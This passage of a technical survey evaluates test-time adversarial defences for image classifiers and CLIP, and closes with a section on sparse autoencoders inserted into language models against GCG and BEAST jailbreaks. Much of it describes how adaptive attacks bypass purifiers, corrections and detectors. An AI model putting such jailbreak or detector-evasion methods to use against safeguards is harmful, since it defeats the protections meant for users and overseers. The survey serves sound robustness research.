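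The attack worked best at λ = 0, where it ignores the defence. They concluded that accounting for the defence only weakens the attack. But, as with closed-loop control, an attack can succeed even if the defence finds something to correct, and this objective never computes the correction. Hwang and colleagues combined the classification loss with D's output in a similar way, and this was no more effective than ignoring the purifier. They also prove nothing about attackers who compute the classification loss on the purified image. Mao and colleagues prove that their correction raises an upper limit on accuracy, but accuracy itself may not rise.

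### Nine defences under adaptive attack

Croce and colleagues evaluated these four methods, closed-loop control, the neural ODE layer and three other defences. SOAP (self-supervised online adversarial purification) changes the image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. ATLD+ changes the image in a single step to make a discriminator classify it as clean. Adaptive denoising purification (ADP) adds noise to the image, removes it in ten steps with a generative model, and averages the classifier's predictions over ten such runs.

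The researchers combined existing attack tools differently for each defence. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which was tested at 2/255. The last column compares each defence's time to classify an image with the base model's.

| Defence | Claimed | Found | Base model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
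| Hedge defence | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Neural ODE layer | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| SOAP | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The first five defences all had adversarially trained base models, and none improved on them. Gaps of one or two points could be due to chance, but AID-Purifier's loss of 5.5 points is harder to explain that way. The other four defences added some robustness to base models that had little or none. ADP added the most, but its 33.7% is still well below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

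With 10,000 queries per image, RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, reduced the model defended with anti-adversaries and the base model to exactly the same accuracy. Even 66.6% overstates the defended model's robust accuracy, because every AutoAttack perturbation that fools the base model also fools the defended one. The true figure can't be much above the 60.53% that Alfarra and colleagues measured for the base model.

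Hedge defence runs for 20 steps from a random start. The researchers used BPDA to compute perturbations through a five-step version, averaging the gradients over four random starts, and then tested the perturbations on the full defence. On two other base models, accuracy was 59.2% with and without the defence for one, and 45.2% with it and 45.0% without it for the other.

The published code for natural supervision takes its comparison images from the same batch as the attacked image, so the researchers let the attacker change the whole batch. They also cut the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit it on one graphics card, which may have weakened the defence. To check whether controlling the batch gave the attacker an unfair advantage, they built a version with separate, hidden comparison images. That version did not improve on the base model even against transferred perturbations.

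AID-Purifier lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 23.3% to 18.2%. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% at a perturbation budget of 12/255. The SVHN base model was unusually weak, since ordinary adversarial training can exceed 40%, and a longer attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to 25.0%.

Against SOAP, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images the defence produced, so that the whole sequence moved towards a wrong label. ADP's developers had used BPDA to skip the cleaning steps. Those steps were differentiable, so Croce and colleagues ran ordinary backpropagation through them and averaged over 200 random draws.

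### How unperturbed images inflated the results

Several of the claimed accuracies came from running AutoAttack on the base model and testing the defended model on the resulting images. As mentioned earlier, this kind of transfer test is flawed because AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no working perturbation or when the base model already misclassifies the image.

Suppose an adversarially trained model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly and AutoAttack fools it on 250 of them. AutoAttack's output then contains 250 attacked images and 750 clean ones. A defence that corrects the predictions on 50 of the attacked images and leaves the rest alone scores 65%, five points above the base model. But AutoAttack also found perturbations that brought the other 600 correctly classified images close to the decision boundary. If the tester had kept those perturbations, the defence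 might have pushed 60 of these images across the boundary and scored 59%.

| Test | Natural supervision | Hedge defence |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack output from the base model | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Highest-loss perturbations from the base model | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| Attack that accounts for the defence | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| Base model alone | 59.4% | 63.0% |

Replacing the unperturbed images lowered the accuracy of both defences by about three points. Making the attack account for the defence lowered it by another five, which eliminated the rest of the apparent gain. There was a sign of this in the original results for natural supervision, where accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (67.79%) than under C&W (63.83%), although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

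### What a sound test requires

Croce and colleagues make six recommendations for testing defences of this kind:

1. Transfer perturbations from the base model and other models, and keep the highest-loss perturbation even when it does not change the label.
2. Check with score-based and decision-based attacks that the defended model is more robust than the base model.
3. Run strong gradient attacks, such as APGD with several losses and restarts, on the whole defence.
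4. If the gradients fail, use BPDA and try several approximations, including gradients at intermediate images.
5. If the defence is random, average over the draws or fix them.
6. Design an attack for the specific defence, and be suspicious if it does worse than one that ignores the defence.

They also want researchers to weigh any gain against the extra computation. Despite their results, they consider test-time defence promising. A fixed network has to handle every attack with the same weights, while a test-time defence can adapt to each image. The extra computation could also become an advantage if it added even more computation for the attacker than for the defender.

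A useful test-time defence would have to stop attackers from bypassing its extra computation, and the nine defences often failed to do this. An attacker can ignore anti-adversaries completely and attack the base model with no more computation than usual. Against hedge defence, perturbations computed through only five of the defence's steps also worked against all 20.

### Rectification by entropy

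Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, add a new signal to existing methods such as SOAP. The entropy of a prediction is low when the model is confident:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C)

Their method, REAL, starts from the observation that attacked images often receive wrong labels with high confidence. If A is the existing method's objective, REAL alternates between two stages:

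- minimise A − β₁H, which makes the model less certain
- minimise A + β₂H, which makes it certain again, ideally of the correct class

The weight β₁ is larger for confident predictions, and β₂ for uncertain ones. REAL skips images that look clean and runs up to five rounds on the rest. It stops early if A is low enough and either H is also low enough or the label has changed.

Low entropy is an unreliable sign of an attack because the attacker can control it. Wu and colleagues base one explanation of hedge defence on the observation that attacks usually produce low-confidence predictions. This is consistent with attacks that stop at the decision boundary, where the model is uncertain, but PGD that continues to raise the loss produces confident predictions.

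On a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, adding REAL to SOAP raised accuracy under the worst of seven attacks from 51.02% to 58.29% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.07% to 78.82%. FGSM was the strongest attack on the combination, while accuracy under PGD was 62.43%. This is a warning sign, because PGD is normally the stronger attack. With a different version of SOAP, the two entropy stages alone lowered accuracy under PGD from 17.29% to 12.58%. Adding the extra rounds and stopping rule raised it to 31.84% but lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten points. The rule that accepts a changed label may explain both effects, because changing the label can correct an attacked image but harms one that the model already classified correctly.

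REAL's evaluation meets some of the recommendations. Ma and colleagues repeated the BPDA attack that broke SOAP, using 1,000 steps and averaging gradients over intermediate images. SOAP alone had 3.6% accuracy on ResNet18. They report that adding REAL improved this by 15%, presumably in percentage points, which would bring accuracy to about 19%. That is a real gain against a serious attack, but it is less than a third of the 62.43% under ordinary PGD, and adversarial training does much better. An attack designed around REAL's thresholds and stopping rule could lower accuracy further.

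Their tests with ADP are much less convincing. ADP alone had 83.93% accuracy under their PGD attack on a WideResNet-28-10, but Croce and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 33.7% on the same architecture. The 92.44% accuracy with REAL is therefore weak evidence of robustness. REAL also increases SOAP's running time from 0.69 to 3.03 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and SOAP was already the slowest of the nine defences.

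### Rectification by attacking again

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, do the exact reverse of an anti-adversary. They raise the loss for the predicted label and stop as soon as the label changes:

S(x + r) = −L(f(x + r), ŷ(x))

If an attack uses the smallest perturbation that works, the attacked image lies just across the decision boundary from the correct class, and a second small perturbation should move it back. But the same procedure gives a wrong label to any image the model had classified correctly, so a separate detector must first select the attacked images.

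With perfect detection, the method restored more than 90% of images from seven untargeted attacks on each of three datasets. Most of these images were very easy to restore. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation from the basic iterative method, a relative of PGD, had an ℓ2 size of 0.27, and a change of about 0.0008 was enough to reverse its effect on the label. A majority vote over 25 noisy copies of each image restored 79.7% of the same images. Morimoto and colleagues used Foolbox's default settings, which probably also weakened the attacks in the tests of NIP.

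Targeted attacks were harder to reverse because they can move an image into a region that does not border the correct class. When FGSM targeted the class the model ranked second on CIFAR-10, the method restored about 96% of the images. The share fell to 27% for the third-ranked class and 12% for the fifth.

A real detector adds its own mistakes. Morimoto and colleagues used one that measures how easily a further attack changes the label. The version that worked best on attacked CIFAR-10 images classified 90.4% of them correctly, averaged over four attacks, and 85.7% of clean images. The other 14.3% of clean images triggered the detector and received wrong labels.

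Measured against the six recommendations, the main gap is that none of the experiments attacks the detector and the rectifier together or transfers perturbations that maximise the loss within a standard budget. A suitable attack would try to place two wrong classes above the correct one:

maximise over permitted δ: (second-highest score among the wrong classes) − (score of the correct class)

If the result is positive, the nearest other region probably also belongs to a wrong class. The model's first label would be wrong if the detector missed the image, and the new label would probably be wrong if the detector caught it.

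## Do corrections in feature space protect vision-language and language models?

Feature-space corrections work well on CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, when the attacker does not know about them. The two best-tested corrections lose nearly all their robustness under attacks designed to defeat them, and several newer ones have not been tested against such attacks. In language models, a sparse autoencoder placed inside the network made attacks on the modified model less successful, but those attacks may have stopped too early.

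### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained them together on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. An embedding is the list of activations that an encoder produces as its output. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the embeddings:

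p_k = exp(cos(f, t_k)/T) / sum over j of exp(cos(f, t_j)/T)

Here f is the image's embedding, t_k is the embedding of the caption for class k, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The constant T is typically 0.01, so small changes in direction can change the probabilities a lot. If the similarity is 0.27 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat", CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 95%. An attack that swaps the two similarities raises the probability of "cat" to 95%.

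CLIP can recognise new classes without further training, but adversarial training on a single dataset damages this ability. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on a dataset of small photographs with three adversarial training methods. Average clean accuracy across 16 other datasets fell from 61.51% to between 40.25% and 51.02%. This loss is the main argument for correcting features at test time instead.

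### Moving an image away from its own embedding

Test-time counterattacks (TTC), the method that Xing and colleagues propose, change the pixels and use the embedding as a guide:

find r that maximises ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ 4/255

The objective contains no label, so it does not steer the image towards the correct class. The idea is that the attack has trapped the image in a bad region of feature space, so moving it elsewhere should help.

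A counterattack can also spoil clean images. TTC therefore first adds weak random noise n and measures how far the embedding moves, relative to its length:

‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Attacked images moved less than clean ones, an effect Xing and colleagues call false stability. If the ratio is 0.2 or more, TTC keeps the noise and stops; otherwise, it runs the counterattack.

Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy on the 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17%. At 4/255, it raised accuracy from 0.09% to 20.63%, while versions of anti-adversaries and hedge defence adapted to CLIP reached only 0.53% and 1.19%. Against the stronger attack, TTC used five counterattack steps instead of two, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 34.00%. A real defender would not know the attacker's budget, so they could not choose the number of steps to match it.

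The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not the counterattack. Xing and colleagues outline an adaptive attack that approximates the counterattack with a single step, but they give no results for it.

### Correcting the embedding itself

*CLIPure* (2025) cleans the image's embedding rather than its pixels. It estimates how likely an embedding is, using either a diffusion model or a cosine similarity, and removes the attack's effect as if it were noise. Its reported accuracy under AutoAttack is 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier method, and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 59.6%.

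The CLIPure paper calls AutoAttack adaptive, but it is a fixed suite of attacks. The reported figures are weak evidence of robustness unless AutoAttack's gradients passed through the purification step. Even if they did, an attack designed for CLIPure could lower the figures considerably.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, also correct the embedding. Their method, augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction (ATAC), makes five altered views of the incoming image: a mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. These changes tend to weaken an adversarial perturbation without changing what the image shows. For each view x_i, ATAC computes a drift vector, and then averages the five:

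d_i = f(x_i) − f(x), and d̄ = (d₁ + … + d₅)/5

If the image contains an attack, all five views should drift back towards the correct class, so their drift vectors should point in similar directions. The drifts of a clean image should be more scattered. ATAC measures their consistency as:

c = (1/5) · [cos(d₁, d̄) + … + cos(d₅, d̄)]

If c is above 0.85, ATAC corrects the embedding and rescales it to length 1. Otherwise it leaves the embedding unchanged. The correction is:

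f* = f(x) + 7d̄

(The paper defines the drifts with the opposite sign. That would push the embedding away from the views, against its own reasoning, so it is probably a slip.)

Even five unrelated drifts of equal length would have a consistency of 1/√5, or about 0.45, because each one contributes to the average. A consistency of 0.85 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.65 between any two drifts.

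Multiplying the drift by 7 moves the embedding far past the average of the views. For example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions, with the correct class at (1, 0) and a wrong class at (0, 1). An attack has moved an image to (0, 1), and two of its views lie at (0.28, 0.96) and (0.6, 0.8). Both views still get the wrong label, and so does their average, (0.44, 0.88). The mean drift from the attacked image to its views is (0.44, −0.12). Adding seven times this drift to the attacked embedding gives (3.08, 0.16), which points almost exactly at the correct class. Averaging features over aligned copies, as Lao and colleagues do, would stop at the average and leave the label wrong.

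### More accurate under attack than without one

When the attacker did not know about ATAC, its average accuracy on 13 datasets under ten-step PGD at 4/255 was 80.94%, compared with 0.11% for undefended CLIP and 33.05% for the best rival. Averaging CLIP's predictions over altered views, without going past the average, gave only 8.63%. Oddly, ATAC's accuracy on clean images was lower than under attack, at 60.20%.

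True robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. On CIFAR-100, ATAC classified 86.27% of attacked images correctly but only 52.65% of clean ones. The attack must therefore have changed the label from wrong to right for at least a third of the images.

Su and Balogh attribute this to the attack's use of the correct label. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from the correct class. The altered views partly undo the push, which reveals its direction, and ATAC then moves the embedding a long way in the opposite direction. This works even on images that CLIP misclassified before the attack, because the direction of the push in effect indicates the correct class.

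They tested the explanation on six datasets by changing how much the attack depended on the correct label.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | With ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| PGD at 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong label | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| PGD that only moves the embedding, with no label | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| Targeted PGD | 0.21% | 35.44% |

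The result at 127.5/255 shows most clearly that these figures do not measure robustness. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. A classifier must then give every image the same label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. ATAC's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.25%, apparently because the larger budget made the direction of the attack easier to recognise.

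When the attack stops at the first wrong label, it leaves a shorter trace, and ATAC's accuracy fell to 54.13%, slightly below its clean accuracy of about 58% on these datasets. Su and Balogh conclude that ATAC's advantage on attacked images over clean ones disappears completely when the attack uses less information about the label. But the advantage remained on DTD, a set of textures, where ATAC had 49.73% accuracy with early stopping and 38.46% on clean images.

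A targeted attack, which never uses the correct label, lowered ATAC's accuracy by more than half, even though the attacker still knew nothing about the defence. Su and Balogh point out that the remaining accuracy matches or exceeds that of most rival defences, but the rivals' figures come from untargeted attacks.

The AutoAttack results also fit the explanation. ATAC's accuracy at 4/255 was 60.23%, almost the same as undefended CLIP's accuracy on clean images (60.76%). AutoAttack returns images unperturbed if CLIP already misclassifies them, so those images contain no trace for ATAC to use. A similar trace may have contributed to NIP's near-total success against attackers unaware of the defence, though nobody seems to have tested this.

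### When the attacker plans for the correction

Su and Balogh designed two adaptive attacks. One makes the drifts consistent so that the correction switches on, and raises the loss after the correction. The other tries to keep the correction off while attacking CLIP itself. They ran two corresponding attacks against TTC, also on six datasets at 4/255.

| Attacker | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the defence | 16.46% | 76.67% |
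| Attacks through the correction | 1.28% | 7.21% |
| Tries to keep the correction off | 2.78% | 24.25% |

Attacking through the correction removed more than 90% of each method's measured accuracy. Keeping ATAC's correction off was harder, because raising the loss for the correct class tends to align the drifts, which turns the correction on. A targeted attack through the correction would avoid this conflict, but the tests did not include one.

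The 7.21% is an upper bound, because the attack took only ten steps and an attacker could also run both attacks and keep whichever one works on a given image. The test was also small, as every percentage is a multiple of 1/240, which suggests 240 images per dataset. The pseudocode for the attack contains the same doubtful sign as the correction formula. If the attack code used that sign but the defence code did not, the attack was optimised against a different correction from the one the defence applied.

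Even so, ATAC compares fairly well with weak adversarial fine-tuning. On the same six datasets, two fine-tuned versions of CLIP averaged 6.8% and 7.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. They have no test-time correction, so ordinary PGD attacks the whole system. Their clean accuracy averaged about 33%, compared with 57% for ATAC. If longer attacks did not lower ATAC's accuracy much further, it would offer about the same small amount of robustness with much higher clean accuracy.

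Hiding the altered views from the attacker would probably not help much. When Su and Balogh applied each flip or rotation with probability one half, ATAC's accuracy under the unaware attack fell from 76.63% to 33.08%.

### Deciding when to correct

TTC's gate often misclassified clean images as attacked. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that much stronger noise gives a better signal. Weak noise moves the embeddings of attacked images slightly less than those of clean ones, but strong noise moves them much further. This may explain why Wu and colleagues found attacked images more sensitive to noise than clean ones, while Xing and colleagues found them less sensitive.

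The new gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 and runs a defence only if the embedding moves by more than 0.85. On a larger CLIP model and eight datasets, replacing TTC's gate with this one raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy under attack was almost unchanged at 69.6%. The defence did not run on about 90% of clean images.

Malik and colleagues also added the gate to anchor-guided one-step movement (AOM), which moves an embedding towards the average embedding of ten noisy copies, or past it. Without the gate, AOM shows the same odd pattern as ATAC:

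| How far AOM moves the embedding | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| To the average | 63.0% | 58.9% |
| 1.2 times as far | 58.6% | 71.5% |
| 1.4 times as far | 55.2% | 73.9% |

Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy only when AOM moves past the average, so AOM is probably also following the trace of the attack. At the largest distance, the gate raised clean accuracy to 72.9% and lowered accuracy under attack only to 72.6%. The gate makes the defence more useful against unaware attackers, but it also hides the warning sign that accuracy under attack is higher than clean accuracy.

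The difference in drift between clean and attacked images largely disappears in adversarially trained CLIP models, so the gate does not work on them. Without test-time correction, two such models had 25.86% and 49.86% accuracy under attack on the eight datasets. The second figure is lower than the results for gated TTC and AOM, but more trustworthy, because the attacker had access to everything that produced the label.

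### Deciding how much to correct

A correction strong enough for a large perturbation can overshoot on a small one. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, therefore set the strength separately for each image. Their method adds weak and then stronger Gaussian noise to the image, measures how far the embedding moves each time (d_low and d_high), and computes the relative increase:

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

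It then makes ten noisy copies of the image, using noise with a standard deviation of:

σ = 0.03 + 0.042r

If the two distances are 0.30 and 0.39, r is 0.3 and σ is about 0.043. If they are 0.20 and 0.50, r is 1.5 and σ is 0.093. ReACT-CLIP averages the embeddings of the noisy copies and moves the original embedding twice the distance to that average.

A second measure, J, records how much the class probabilities change when the image is altered slightly. The correction runs only if r + J is at least 0.7. Adding J raised the share of clean images that the method correctly leaves alone from 74.22% to 95.44%.

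The table gives average accuracies on 12 datasets under ten-step PGD. AOM, which uses the same noise for every image, was the best of the rival methods at all four budgets.

| Budget | AOM | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 55.86% | 58.47% |
| 4/255 | 49.62% | 61.04% |
| 8/255 | 30.83% | 59.92% |
| 16/255 | 13.33% | 59.83% |

Adjusting the strength clearly helps against these attacks, but it is a warning sign that accuracy stays level while the budget grows sixteenfold. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 could use the perturbation for 1/255, so true robust accuracy at the larger budget cannot exceed 58.47%. In a test with 100 PGD steps on nine datasets, accuracy even rose, from 58.99% at 1/255 to 64.25% at 16/255. Larger perturbations seem easier for the method to recognise and reverse, as they were for ATAC.

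### Which of the 2026 methods faced an informed attacker?

In the main experiments on drift gating and ReACT-CLIP, including ReACT-CLIP's AutoAttack tests, the attacks targeted CLIP without any added defence. Malik and colleagues argue that this is realistic because attackers can download the public model but may not know what a particular user has added to it. This reasonably describes some attackers. But ATAC lost about 69 percentage points when its attacker knew about the correction, so these results give little idea of how well the newer methods would withstand an attacker who knew about them.

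Backdoor as Probe (BaP) did face an adaptive attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, measure the average attack-induced feature shift at one hidden layer, using 1,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. They keep the part of the shift that lies in directions clean activations rarely use, weighted towards the least used, and call the resulting direction t. They then edit the layer's weights W:

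W′ = W + y tᵀ/‖t‖²

As a result, activations along t produce an extra output along a direction y that the defender chose. If the output along y is large, BaP treats the image as attacked and changes its pixels by up to 4/255. Two steps move the image's embedding away from its current position, much as in TTC, and a third moves the image's hidden activations towards the normal range for clean images.

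Under attacks of size 1/255, BaP raised average accuracy on 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. Most of the gain came from moving away from the current embedding. Without the two steps that do this, accuracy under attack was only 22.3%, so pulling activations back towards normal was not enough by itself.

The adaptive attack raised the edited model's loss while keeping the output along y small. On ImageNet at 1/255, it lowered BaP's accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%. Putting more weight on avoiding detection weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 34.7%. BaP seems to have held up better than ATAC, but this test was easier. The budget was a quarter of that used against ATAC, the attack took only ten steps, and it did not compute the loss after the pixel correction. An attack through the correction step could lower accuracy well below 27.2%.

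### Sparse autoencoders inside language models

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, apply a related idea to language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful output it should refuse. The researchers insert an already trained sparse autoencoder after one layer of the model, so that every later layer receives the rebuilt activations:

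ĥ = decoder(encoder(h))

The method rebuilds activations from only a few active dictionary entries, which is meant to separate features that superposition packs into the same neurons. The hope is that the rebuilt activations lose whatever the attack depends on. The method leaves the model's own weights unchanged and does not detect attacks or try to recover clean activations.

The most informative test attacks the modified models themselves. Across six models, the median success rate of one published jailbreak method, GCG, was 55.0% on the original models and 19.05% on the modified ones. For another, BEAST, it fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. (One caption in the paper labels these as transfer results, but the table and main text describe attacks on the modified models.)

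In the transfer tests, GCG attacks made for the original models succeeded about as often on modified models (7.50%) as on other original models (8.75%). With BEAST, the rates were 8.20% on modified models and 15.25% on other original ones.

The findings about sparsity and depth also come from transfer tests, so they may not hold for an attacker who targets the modified model. On one model, allowing 310 active entries instead of 11 raised the success rate of transferred attacks from 0.9% to 21.2%. Autoencoders gave the most protection in early layers and the least in late ones, but an autoencoder in an early layer could make the model produce more harmful output even without an attack.

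Saiyed and colleagues argue that the protection does not come from gradient masking, because gradients can pass through the autoencoder. But those gradients could still be less useful to an attacker, and GCG did make slower progress on the modified models and end at a higher loss. BEAST does not use gradients, so its lower success rate is better evidence of a real effect.

Longer attacks might still recover much of the difference. When the researchers tripled the length of GCG on a modified LLaMA model, the resulting attacks succeeded on original models 64% of the time, up from 24%. The comparison does not include the longer attacks' success rate on the modified model itself, so the 19.05% figure could partly reflect an attack that had not finished.
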